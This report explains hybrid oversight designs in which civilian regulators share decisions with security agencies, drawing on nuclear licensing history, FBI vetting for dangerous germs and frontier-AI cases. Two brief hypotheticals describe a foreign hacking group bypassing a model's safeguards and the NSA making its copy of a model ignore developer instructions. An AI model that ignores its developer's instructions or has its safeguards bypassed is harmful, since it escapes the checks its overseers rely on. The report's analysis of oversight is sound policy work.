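# Hybrid Designs for AI Oversight: Civilian Regulators Working with National-Security Agencies

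## What it means to share regulation with security agencies

Governments regulate most dangerous products in the open. A civilian agency reads a company's evidence, grants or refuses permission, publishes its reasons and defends them in court if someone sues. Intelligence and defense agencies mostly work from secret files and explain little. Some decisions need both kinds of institution. In a hybrid design, a civilian body and one or more national-security agencies each hold a defined part of the same regulatory decision. The United States has long used such arrangements to decide who may handle dangerous germs, which foreign firms may own telephone networks and which technologies companies may export. Officials have recently begun to build them for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level yet built.

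### Why frontier AI raises the problem

In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public for programming, office work and research. Claude Mythos 5, which had some safeguards removed, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model could also predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. This helps people design gene therapies, but Anthropic warned that it could also help someone design a dangerous virus. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes later models released in the same way, with the safeguarded version open to everyone and the other open to organizations that apply for access.

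OpenAI faces the same overlap, though it does not divide its products this way. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed and the first to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability on its internal scale. With the right tools, a model at that level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

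No single institution holds all the facts needed to judge such a model. The company knows how it trained the model and sees what customers do with it, while civilian scientists hold much of the relevant biological knowledge. For the tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), an academic collaborator supplied unpublished measurements of how three bat coronaviruses enter cells, and a survey of 14 outside experts helped OpenAI choose the score that would signal danger. The nonprofit SecureBio also examined versions of the model before release.

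Knowledge of nuclear weapons is largely classified, so a private company cannot easily judge alone whether its models pose a nuclear risk. Anthropic acknowledged this when it described its work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), NNSA staff began probing Anthropic's models in April 2024, and the company believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

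The two sides then built a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations, to spot worrying ones about nuclear weapons. Neither could open its records to the other, because the NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic its users' data. So the NNSA wrote a list of warning signs at a secrecy level low enough to share. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier and ran it on hundreds of invented prompts, and NNSA staff checked whether it had labelled them correctly.

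That was a voluntary project between a company and an agency. Regulation adds the power to forbid, and no general AI regulator in the United States holds that power. In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* (June 2026), Michael Froman, who heads the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote that the country still had no comprehensive federal AI law, even though the government had begun to treat the newest models as potential security threats. He argued that officials were left to improvise with powers such as export controls.

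### What makes a design hybrid

A hybrid design lies between purely civilian regulation and regulation by a security agency alone. The Food and Drug Administration is a purely civilian regulator. It can judge a new blood-pressure drug without help from the intelligence services, using evidence it gathers mostly from the manufacturer, and a patient or a competitor can find out why it approved the drug. At the other extreme, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, decides whether most defense contractors may hold classified material, and no civilian regulator takes part.

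The definition includes the word "defined" because officials in different agencies talk to each other all the time. Freeman and Rossi (2012) point out in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* that much of this informal contact is hard for outsiders to see or evaluate. A design is hybrid if a statute, a presidential order or a written agreement gives the intelligence agency a set role; a phone call from an intelligence officer to a regulator is not enough. Written agreements, usually called memoranda of understanding, are the weakest of these because courts generally cannot enforce them and an unhappy agency can stop cooperating.

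Hybrid designs are one case of what Freeman and Rossi call "shared regulatory space", a term the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) also used in its recommendation on coordination among agencies. Sometimes Congress gives two agencies nearly the same job, as with the two federal antitrust enforcers. In hybrid designs, the agencies more often have different missions but must cooperate on a particular task, as conservation land managers and anti-smuggling police do on the Mexican border. Secrecy makes this harder, since one agency may be unable to tell the other what it knows.

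### Four questions about any shared decision

An organization chart rarely makes clear who controls a decision. Four questions bring it out:

- Who sees the evidence? This includes the company's test results and any intelligence about how criminals or foreign states might use the product.
- Who recommends? Someone has to turn the evidence into advice, and busy senior officials often accept the advice they receive.
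- Who decides? This is the person or body whose signature permits, forbids or attaches conditions.
- Who answers for the result? When the decision turns out badly, somebody has to explain it to a court, to Congress and to the public.

In the nuclear project, Anthropic saw the users' conversations and the NNSA saw the weapons files. The NNSA recommended which warning signs to look for. Anthropic decided to deploy the filter, and it answers to its customers when the filter flags an innocent discussion of the news.

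The answers can differ in the same way within government. Under *Executive Order 14409* (2026), as printed in the Federal Register, several departments design the review of AI models, but the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) asks who will run the order's tests, who has the final say, and who might sway the outcome without a formal role, such as former officials or companies with access to the president.

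### Grades of participation

The table lists five degrees to which a security agency can take part in a civilian decision, from weakest to strongest. It uses the NSA and an imaginary civilian AI regulator as the example.

| Grade | What the security agency may do | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Supply facts, which the regulator uses as it sees fit | The NSA reports that foreign hackers are using a certain model |
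| Consultation | Give its views before the decision | The regulator must hear the NSA, then may license the model against its advice |
| Recommendation | Give formal advice that the regulator must answer | The NSA advises a month's delay, and the regulator must agree or explain in writing why not |
| Concurrence | Agree or block | The regulator cannot license the model until the NSA consents |
| Decision | Decide the matter itself | The NSA permits or forbids the release, and the civilian body only advises |

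American law has versions of most of these, and Freeman and Rossi arrange them by how much each burdens the agency in charge. Under the federal pesticide law, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) "may consult" other agencies about registering a product, which adds little to what it could do anyway. Before making rules under the same law, it must ask the secretaries of agriculture and health for their views. If they reply in writing within 30 days, the EPA must publish their comments along with its own response, which a court can later examine.

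Recommendations carry even more weight when Congress makes them the default, so that the agency making the decision must justify rejecting them. For example, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which licenses hydroelectric dams, may reject certain recommendations from other agencies only if it publishes findings that following them would conflict with its legal duties.

An agency whose concurrence is required can veto a decision, and the defense secretary already has this power over some civilian licenses. The same energy commission needs the secretary's agreement before it authorizes a liquefied natural gas terminal that would affect military training. Congress can also let one agency set a standard that binds another. The EPA limits radioactive releases from nuclear waste sites, for example, and the nuclear regulator's licenses must comply with those limits. A similar AI law might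 let the NSA set a ceiling on AI systems' hacking ability and let a civilian body decide whether to license each system below it.

A role labeled consultation can work as a veto. Federal agencies must consult the wildlife services before major actions that might endanger a protected species, and an agency that ignores the advice risks penalties and a defeat in court. Classified advice could have a similar effect, because an official who cannot read the file has little basis for overruling the people who can.

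### Classification and clearances

Federal officials classify information when its release could harm national security. The level depends on the damage they expect from disclosure: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. The Atomic Energy Act separately covers information about nuclear weapons design, making it secret from the moment someone creates it, even if no official has marked it.

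A security clearance is the government's finding, after a background investigation, that it can trust a person with classified information up to a given level. To see a particular file, a cleared person must also need the information for their work. For the most sensitive programs, they must also be on the program's own access list.

To read classified evidence, a civilian regulator needs staff whom the government has vetted and cleared to see it, secure rooms and computers, and an agency willing to share it. Even then, the regulator cannot reveal the evidence when it publicly explains its decisions, and often cannot share it with the company whose product it is judging. Officials can sometimes write a version with the sensitive parts removed, as the NNSA did with its list of warning signs.

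Agencies have separate rules for handling companies' secrets, such as unreleased products and customers' data. For example, a 2005 agreement between the energy commission and the futures-market regulator set out how one could request trading data from the other and with whom it could then share the data.

### Commissions and departments

Civilian regulators in the United States come in two main forms. An executive department, such as Commerce or the Treasury, has a single head whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent and can dismiss at any time. An independent commission has several members who serve fixed terms and decide by vote. Usually only a bare majority of them belong to the president's party. For most of the past century, Congress could bar the president from dismissing commissioners without a reason such as neglect of duty.

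The Supreme Court removed most of that protection on June 29, 2026, when it held 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The president can now likely do the same to the members of dozens of similar bodies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The Federal Reserve is an exception, because the Court upheld its governors' protection the same day.

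The distinction between departments and commissions affects how disputes are resolved in hybrid designs. When a department and a security agency disagree, either can escalate the matter to more senior officials and finally to the president. Commissions used to stand partly outside that chain of command. They now differ mainly in procedure, because several members have to meet and vote. Congress could strengthen this difference by requiring a quorum or a larger majority, though this would slow decisions.

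### The main American bodies

- The NSA, part of the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive computer systems. (The department has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains.)
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, works to protect civilian networks and physical infrastructure such as power and water systems.
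- The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates federal crimes and foreign spying, and checks the backgrounds of people who seek access to certain dangerous materials.
- The NNSA maintains the country's nuclear weapons and works to stop others from acquiring them.
- The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses civilian reactors and nuclear materials.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses the use of the airwaves and international telecommunications services.
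- Team Telecom, a committee chaired by the Attorney General, advises the FCC on security risks from foreign ownership.
- The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), chaired by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments for security risk.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in the Commerce Department, licenses exports of sensitive goods and technology.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also in Commerce, tests AI models within the department's standards institute.

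### Expertise, secrecy and accountability

Designs that look very different can be compared on three tests: expertise, secrecy and accountability. The first is whether the people who recommend and decide have the technical skill and the facts they need, including the secret ones. The second is whether the design protects information whose release would do real harm, whether that information belongs to the government, a company or a company's users. The third is whether outsiders can find out who made a decision and why, and can get a mistake corrected.

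Adding agencies can weaken or strengthen accountability. Freeman and Rossi note that shared authority can make government harder for Congress and the public to monitor in some cases and easier in others.

Improving a design on one test can make it worse on another. Suppose a civilian regulator is about to license a new model, and the regulator's engineers have found no serious fault. The NSA has been reading a foreign hacking group's messages and knows the group can bypass the model's safeguards. If the NSA doesn't tell the regulator, its access to the messages stays secret and the regulator can publish all its reasons, but the regulator grants the license without knowing the most important fact.

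If the NSA instead briefs two cleared employees of the regulator, the regulator makes a better-informed decision, but it cannot explain why it refused the license. The company may have blocked the trick a week earlier, but it would not know to mention this, and a judge who reads the public record will find no reason for the refusal. The regulator could describe the trick to the company, which could then respond or fix the fault. But if the hackers find out, they will change how they communicate, and the NSA will lose its source.

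## How nuclear regulation was separated from weapons work

Giving secret work and open decisions to different agencies can stop the secret work from distorting the decisions. Under this separation of functions, the agency that regulates a technology does not also promote it or build weapons with it. The United States separated nuclear regulation from promotion and weapons work in 1974, when Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The two sides still need each other for a few tasks, such as judging terrorist threats and approving exports, which makes this a hybrid design with a narrow overlap.

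### One agency with three jobs

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946, a year after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Civilians ran it, but its first priority was weapons. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), written by two Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff historians, describes the original arrangement as a virtual government monopoly. Private companies had little access to the technical data and could not use nuclear energy commercially, so the AEC had no private industry to regulate.

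In 1954 Congress passed a new Atomic Energy Act that opened civilian nuclear power to private companies, mostly because officials feared that the Soviet Union or Britain would overtake the United States in the field. The act left the Atomic Energy Commission with three jobs: making weapons, encouraging commercial nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards.

A utility that wanted to build a reactor sent a safety analysis to the Atomic Energy Commission. The commission's regulatory staff and a panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, each reviewed it and sent recommendations to the commissioners, who made the final decision. The regulatory staff did not work on weapons, but the commissioners were responsible for the bomb program and the growth of the industry as well as for safety.

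Many at the AEC worried more about too much regulation than too little. Commissioner Willard Libby warned in 1955 that nuclear power might be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". The next year a group of utilities asked to build a reactor on the shore of Lake Erie. It was a fast breeder, designed to produce more fuel than it uses. The outside experts had reservations about its safety, but the commissioners granted the construction permit. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though little radioactivity escaped.

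### How the AEC lost public trust

By 1971 the AEC was arguing with critics about several hazards, including the emergency systems that pump water into a reactor if a pipe breaks and the normal coolant escapes. Without that water, the fuel can melt. In tests on a small model, the emergency water did not cool the core as designers had expected. The AEC set up a task force to study the problem, but published interim safety criteria in June 1971, before the task force had finished. Walker and Wellock conclude that the AEC acted hastily to protect public confidence and avoid licensing delays.

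The Union of Concerned Scientists, founded two years earlier, attacked the criteria as too vague to mean anything. Some scientists at the AEC's laboratories also had doubts. The AEC opened public hearings in early 1972. They took 135 days over a year and a half, filled more than 22,000 pages of transcript, and exposed disagreements among the AEC's experts that the public would otherwise have struggled to discover. The final rule made only small changes to the interim criteria, though Walker and Wellock consider those changes important.

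The AEC also lost in court. A 1970 law, the National Environmental Policy Act, required federal agencies to consider how their actions would affect the environment. The AEC feared that full reviews would delay new plants, so it planned to rely on other agencies' assessments and have its licensing boards consider environmental questions only when someone in the case raised them. Environmentalists sued over the Calvert Cliffs plant, then under construction on the Chesapeake Bay. In July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled for them, holding that the AEC's reading of the law "makes a mockery of the Act".

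In both disputes, critics suspected the AEC of protecting the industry's timetable. Neither dispute was about weapons. As Walker and Wellock point out, the regulatory staff had imposed many requirements over the industry's protests, but the AEC got little credit for this while it was also promoting the technology.

People who wanted more reactors had their own reasons to support a split. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, President Nixon asked Congress to create an agency that would focus on licensing plants and, presumably, license them faster. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own history, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that the agency regulating it should not also promote it.

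### What Congress divided in 1974

The *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* abolished the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). It gave licensing to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and most of the AEC's other work, including the military divisions, to the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA). Both agencies opened on January 19, 1975. ERDA became part of the new Department of Energy in October 1977, as Wellock and Boyle (2025) recount in *Atomic Fission*.

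| Job | Before 1975 | From 1975 | Today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing civilian reactors | AEC | NRC | NRC |
| Promoting nuclear power | AEC | ERDA | Energy Department |
| Making nuclear weapons | AEC | ERDA | NNSA, within the Energy Department |
| Overseeing safety at weapons plants | AEC | ERDA | Energy Department, including the NNSA |

The NRC is an independent five-member commission that does not build reactors or make nuclear weapons, so safety findings no longer have to pass through officials who do.

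Congress based the NRC's authority over government nuclear facilities partly on their purpose, and left weapons plants outside it. A new government demonstration reactor needs an NRC license if it supplies a utility's grid or is meant to prove a design for commercial use. The NRC also licenses certain government plants that make commercial reactor fuel containing plutonium.

The national laboratories of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) went to the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), along with much of the country's nuclear expertise. Congress therefore required other agencies to carry out research for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) at the NRC's request and expense. This gives the regulator access to government scientists without giving the agencies that employ them a say in licensing.

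### The weapons side after 1974

The Secretary of Energy oversaw the nuclear weapons program along with offices that dealt with oil reserves, household appliances and basic science. In 1999 a House committee chaired by Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen design information about American nuclear warheads. A presidential advisory panel led by former senator Warren Rudman then concluded that the department could not reform itself and that the weapons program needed its own chain of command. Congress responded by creating the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which opened in March 2000.

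The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is part of the Department of Energy, but its staff take orders only from their own administrator and the department's top leaders. Congress set the NNSA apart in this way to protect secrets. In 1974, it had separated nuclear regulation from weapons work to protect safety reviews.

The second boundary has worked poorly. In 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee and reached the building that stores its highly enriched uranium. In 2014 a congressional advisory panel concluded that the reform had not produced the effective agency Congress wanted.

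### What still crosses the line

The NRC does not gather intelligence, but it must decide how strong an attack a power plant's guards should be able to repel. It sets this standard in a "design basis threat", a description of the attackers a plant must be ready for. NRC staff with clearances study reports from intelligence and law-enforcement agencies, then propose how many attackers to assume and which weapons they might carry. The NRC, rather than the intelligence agencies, makes the final decision. The published rule gives only an outline because the details would help a real attacker.

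Outsiders have trouble checking a decision like this. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, examined this one in 2006. It found that NRC staff had softened parts of a draft after the industry objected, which made it look as if companies had influenced the threat assessment.

Exports also cross the line. Suppose an American company wants to build a reactor in India. It needs an NRC license to ship the reactor's main components and fuel. To share designs or train Indian engineers, it needs a separate authorization from the energy secretary, through a program that the NNSA runs. (The Commerce Department licenses some other equipment.)

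The two sides have unequal say in each other's decisions. The energy secretary must obtain the State Department's concurrence for a technology transfer but need only consult the NRC. The NRC cannot license an export until the executive branch has judged that the export would not harm the country's defense and security. The NRC may still refuse a license after a favorable judgment, as it did in 1980.

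### Tarapur, 1980

The United States supplied uranium fuel for India's Tarapur power station. India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974, and it refused to open all its nuclear sites to international inspectors. In 1978 Congress made international inspection of all nuclear sites a condition of nuclear exports to countries like India, after a grace period of about two years.

Two applications to export fuel to Tarapur, covering almost 40 metric tons of uranium, were pending when the grace period ended. The State Department recommended approval, arguing that the grace period still covered them because the exporter had applied before September 10, 1979, and had reasonably planned to ship before March 10, 1980.

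The commissioners disagreed, concluding in their *Memorandum and Order* (1980) that Congress had meant the condition to take effect on a fixed date, whatever an exporter had planned. They also found that India's assurances did not meet other legal conditions. The formal vote was 4–0, and the one absent commissioner would have voted the same way.

The commissioners added that their refusal "should not be read as a recommendation one way or the other". Congress had given them a list of legal conditions to apply, but had left the president to decide whether withholding the fuel would seriously damage efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons or otherwise endanger national security.

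Commissioner Victor Gilinsky wrote separately that the State Department had already announced that the president was prepared to approve the export himself if the NRC refused. Gilinsky warned that other countries would soon ask for the same exemption. He also noted that India had enough fuel to run the reactors until 1983, so the shipments were not urgent.

President Carter approved the exports on June 19. In *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India*, Carter (1980) told Congress that cutting off the fuel could set back the cause the commissioners were defending. India might claim that the United States had broken their agreement, then feel free to extract plutonium from the used fuel it already held. He also wanted closer ties with India after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

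Congress could stop the shipment only if both chambers passed a resolution against it. The House passed it on September 18, by 298 votes to 98 according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the dispute. (The League of Conservation Voters' *Sale of Nuclear Fuel to India* (1980) gives 299 to 98.) Six days later, after Carter telephoned wavering senators from Air Force One, the Senate rejected the resolution by 48 to 46, so Congress did not block the fuel.

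The NRC could not prevent the export, but it made the president take responsibility for it. The commissioners published their legal reasons, Carter had to give his own, and members of Congress voted on the record. If a single agency had handled the decision, the disagreement might have stayed in internal memos. Congress has less power today, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that it cannot overturn such executive decisions without passing a law, which the president could veto.

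### The argument for separation

The case for separate agencies is an argument about conflicts of interest. It has four premises:

1. **The jobs sometimes require opposite decisions.** A safety reviewer may want another year of tests on a reactor that a promoter wants to switch on now.
2. **An agency with both jobs will tend to neglect safety.** Presidents and members of Congress notice a new power station or warhead, but rarely an accident that did not happen. In the 1950s the AEC's own overseers in Congress pressed it to build reactors faster.
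3. **Outsiders cannot tell which job shaped a decision.** Even a sound safety judgment then looks suspect, especially if some of the evidence is secret.
4. **A separate regulator brings the conflict into the open.** Anyone who wants to override its judgment has to do so visibly, as Carter did.

If these claims are true, separation is worthwhile as long as its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. The regulator loses everyday contact with the government's best experts, and the two agencies may duplicate work or delay each other.

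The AEC's history is strong evidence that mixed duties destroy trust, but weaker evidence that they cause accidents. The best-known American reactor accident, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, happened in 1979, four years after the split. Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but Walker and Wellock report that nobody had put the information together and passed it on. The NRC had less reason than the AEC to overlook bad news, but it still needed staff to look for it.

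Congress left the old arrangement in place for weapons plants, which the Energy Department both ran and judged for safety. In the 1980s the public learned of serious contamination around several of them, including a uranium plant at Fernald, Ohio. These plants are only a rough comparison, since many were old and handled unusually dangerous materials, but secrecy and self-regulation had clearly made the problems easier to hide.

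In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent body whose staff can enter the Energy Department's nuclear weapons plants and read classified files. The board sends recommendations to the energy secretary, who must publicly accept or reject them and explain any rejection. It cannot license a plant, fine anyone or order a shutdown. This arrangement provides expertise, access to secrets and some public accountability, while the department makes the final decisions. A similar board could suit an AI system that the military builds for itself, which a civilian regulator is unlikely to license.

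A regulator separated from other government missions can still be influenced by the companies it oversees. In 2001, NRC staff wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio shut down for inspection by the end of the year, but the NRC let it run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that concern about the owner's costs had played a large part in the delay. Barack Obama, then running for president, said in 2007 that the industry had captured the NRC.

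### The 2025 orders

President Trump made the opposite complaint in *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), accusing the NRC of guarding against remote risks "instead of efficiently promoting safe, abundant nuclear energy". On this view, a regulator with only a safety mission is also biased, because people blame it for accidents but not for clean power plants that never get built.

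Trump's main evidence was that 133 of the reactors the country authorized between 1954 and 1978 were completed, while only two of those the NRC had authorized since then had entered commercial operation. These numbers don't measure how much of the decline was the NRC's fault. Walker and Wellock report that by 1986 utilities had gone eight years without ordering a new plant and were canceling many they had planned. During the 1980s the NRC gave full-power licenses to more than 40 reactors, most of which had received their construction permits earlier.

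The order made "facilitating nuclear power" part of the NRC's mission. It also set an 18-month limit for deciding on a new reactor and required the NRC to shrink the outside advisory committee to the legal minimum. Trump cited a 2024 law in which Congress told the NRC to work efficiently and not "unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) described this as a directive to "rapidly promote nuclear power" while ensuring safety. That description goes further than the law's wording, because a regulator can avoid needless obstacles without becoming a promoter.

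A second order put more reactors under the Energy Department's authority. In Executive Order 14301, Trump declared that advanced reactors fall within the department's jurisdiction if it has sufficient control over them and they do not produce commercial electricity (Federal Register, 2025). Private companies could therefore test these reactors without an NRC license. The department would both promote the technology and approve the tests, much as the AEC once did.

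The order set a goal of having three such reactors reach criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by July 4, 2026. *Trump DOE hits its target on small nuclear reactors* (Acharya and Tamborrino, 2026) reported that the third had done so by July 2. The Department of Energy (2026) soon announced a fourth, which ran at zero power, sustaining a reaction but producing almost no heat. These tests show that the department can move quickly, but they provide little evidence of whether the designs can run safely for decades near a city.

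A company that wants to sell electricity still needs the NRC's approval, but it is unclear how far the NRC will rely on the other departments' work. Trump's order said the NRC should look only at new risks in designs that the Defense or Energy Department had tested and shown to work safely, and not revisit risks the departments had already addressed.

The rule the NRC completed in October 2026 is more cautious. Under *NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized by U.S. Department of Energy*, a company may use an earlier authorization as evidence that its design is safe, but it must show how that authorization satisfies the NRC's own requirements and account for any changes in the design, site or hazards. The NRC will still evaluate each commercial project independently, according to its announcement in Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026).

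Under the rule, the other departments supply evidence and the NRC decides, but a reviewer facing an 18-month deadline may hesitate to repeat tests that another department has already accepted. The rule is too new for anyone to know whether this will happen.

In July the NRC also proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) called it possibly the most consequential in a generation. An October rule is meant to finish most contested hearings in about a year and the simplest in six months, Newsroom America reported. In November the NRC limited the outside advisory committee to new designs and other significant safety issues, according to *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

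Faster hearings need not make reactors less safe, but hearings and outside experts were two of the main ways the public learned of doubts inside the AEC. The NRC also has less protection from the White House than Congress intended, since Trump dismissed one of its commissioners in June 2025. The agencies remain separate, but the president has brought their goals closer together.

### What an AI equivalent would separate

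For AI, separation would mean that the body deciding whether a company may release a model does not also promote the AI industry or use models for spying, cyberattacks or weapons. A military command that relied on a company's model would be a poor judge of whether that company should withdraw it. A licensing office in the Commerce Department would have a milder conflict of interest, because the department also promotes American business.

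Some proposals would deliberately combine these roles. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an international agency that would both spread the benefits of AI and check that countries follow safety rules. It would be modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology and inspects their nuclear sites. An international body may need to offer benefits because it cannot force countries to join. A national regulator can compel companies by law, so it has less reason to accept the conflict of interest that comes with combining the roles.

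Belfield also argues that AI, like nuclear energy, is easy to locate, because training a frontier model takes huge, expensive data centers and chips from very few suppliers. This would help a regulator find the companies it needs to oversee, but not separate civilian from military work, since the same data center can train a model for both.

The government can usually separate civilian reactors from military ones. Both use the same physics, but the NRC can close a power station without affecting a submarine. An AI model, by contrast, is a file of numbers, called weights, that anyone who has it can copy. A hospital and an intelligence agency might use identical copies, or versions that differ only in their safeguards, like the two Anthropic released in June 2026.

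Suppose the NSA finds a way to make its copy of the model ignore the developer's instructions. The hospital's copy probably has the same flaw. The civilian regulator would want the company to fix the flaw in every copy, but the NSA might want to keep it secret so it could use it against foreign users of the model. If the regulator ordered the company to withdraw the model, the NSA might also lose a tool it depended on.

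Congress could divide oversight of AI models at the point of public release, much as it made the NRC responsible for demonstration reactors that supply the grid. A civilian regulator would control what companies offer to the public, and security agencies would be responsible for the copies they use themselves. The regulator would need a right to be told about flaws found in those copies.

Drawing the line at release would also leave a gap, because a foreign government could steal a model's weights before then. Belfield expects companies may need help from intelligence agencies to defend against such theft. Those agencies would then be working inside the companies before the civilian regulator had a model to review.

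## How the FBI vets people for the Federal Select Agent Program

Congress separated regulators from weapons makers when it split up the Atomic Energy Commission. For dangerous germs, it left almost everything to civilian agencies and gave the FBI one small job. This is a hybrid design called bounded vetting, in which a security agency answers a closed question about each applicant and civilian experts decide the rest.

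A question is closed if lawmakers have defined in advance what counts as a yes and officials can look up the answer, as with "Has this person been convicted of a serious crime?" "Can we trust this person with anthrax?" is open, even though it also has a yes-or-no answer, because two careful officials could weigh the same facts differently.

The Federal Select Agent Program controls germs and toxins that could severely harm people, animals or crops, such as anthrax, Ebola, foot-and-mouth disease and ricin. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs it with the Agriculture Department.

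### Two laws after the anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to news organizations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. At the time, a laboratory had to register to send or receive the listed germs, but not to keep them.

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act that October. Among much else, it made it a crime for certain people to possess the listed germs. U.S. Code's *Title 18* now has nine categories of these "restricted persons":

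- people under indictment for a crime that carries more than a year in prison
- people convicted of such a crime
- fugitives
- unlawful drug users
- people in the country illegally
- people officially found mentally incompetent or committed to a mental institution
- people with a dishonorable discharge from the military
- citizens of countries that the State Department lists as sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent US residents, and anyone working for those governments
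- members and agents of terrorist organizations

In June 2002 Congress added the rest of the system in the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act. Laboratories now had to register to keep the germs, and the attorney general had to check the name of everyone who would handle them. The FBI does these checks and may search government databases only to find out whether a person falls into a listed category.

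Besides people in the nine categories, the FBI reports anyone whom a federal law-enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of a terrorist crime, of knowing involvement with a terrorist or violent group, or of being a foreign agent. The U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins* requires the health secretary to deny access to a restricted person. If someone is only under suspicion, the secretary decides after consulting the attorney general.

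Answering the question can therefore take judgment. Unlike a conviction, which is a public fact, a suspicion may rest on an informant or an intercepted call, and the secretary may need to know how good the evidence is.

Closed lists also need upkeep. In 2004 Congress defined which agents the criminal ban covered by citing two numbered sections of the health department's rules. When the department renumbered its rules the next year, ricin and Ebola ended up in a section the ban didn't cite. A judge dismissed a ricin charge for this reason in 2018, and Congress fixed the law in 2019.

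### From application to access

Suppose a university wants to study the bacterium that causes plague. It registers with the CDC, because plague mainly threatens people. For foot-and-mouth disease it would register with the Agriculture Department, and for anthrax, which both agencies regulate, it could register with either. The university describes its rooms, its planned experiments and its safety and security measures. It also names a responsible official, an employee with the authority to enforce the rules.

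CDC staff review the plans and inspect the laboratory before approving it. This can be slow. The Federal Select Agent Program approved seven new registrations in 2024, including one with an application from 2019.

The university then decides which employees need to handle the bacterium, and each of them sends the FBI a form and fingerprints. According to the FBI's *BRAG SRA Overview*, analysts search criminal, immigration, national-security and other databases and report the result to the civilian agency. The FBI calls this check a security risk assessment. Its analysts don't consider whether the experiment is worthwhile or the applicant is a competent scientist.

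The CDC grants or refuses access, and an approval lasts three years. A refused applicant can ask the health department for a review and then go to court. Under the matching agriculture law, reprinted by FindLaw, reviewing officials may rely on evidence that the applicant never sees. A judge can also read such evidence privately, and may order the government to give the applicant a summary.

A restricted person can still enter the laboratory, for example to repair a freezer. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Acceptable Conditions for Allowing a "Restricted Person" Access* (2017) requires staff to lock the germs away first and have an approved colleague escort the visitor the whole time. The policy defines "access" as holding a germ or being able to get hold of one.

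Once work begins, civilian inspectors can visit the laboratory without warning. They can suspend or revoke its registration or refer it for fines. They also tell the FBI about security problems, such as a missing vial or an unapproved person in a storage room.

The checks caused delays at first. The FBI set up its vetting unit in West Virginia in April 2003, and by November it had 3,855 applications pending, 628 of them for more than 45 days. It had cut the total to 401 by June 2004, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Inspection of the FBI's Security Risk Assessment Program* (2005).

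### What the program reports

At the end of 2024, 230 laboratories and other organizations were registered and 8,902 people were approved to handle the germs. During the year the program granted 4,210 approvals, including renewals, and the FBI identified 18 restricted persons, or about one for every 234 approvals. Seven were in the country illegally, six had serious convictions, and three were unlawful drug users. One was under indictment, and one had been found mentally incompetent.

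Four of the 18 appealed and lost. According to the Federal Select Agent Program, one of three appeals succeeded in 2023, so the records or the FBI's reading of them are sometimes wrong.

These numbers can't measure how well the vetting works, because people who know they would fail may never apply, and nobody can count the dangerous people who passed. The published breakdown also leaves out anyone refused on suspicion alone.

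The program recorded nine losses and no thefts in 2024. One laboratory recovered what it had lost, and the other eight cases resulted from poor record-keeping, such as using up a sample without noting it. There were also 273 "releases", none of which made anyone ill. The term covers needle pricks, spills and animal bites as well as escapes from a laboratory.

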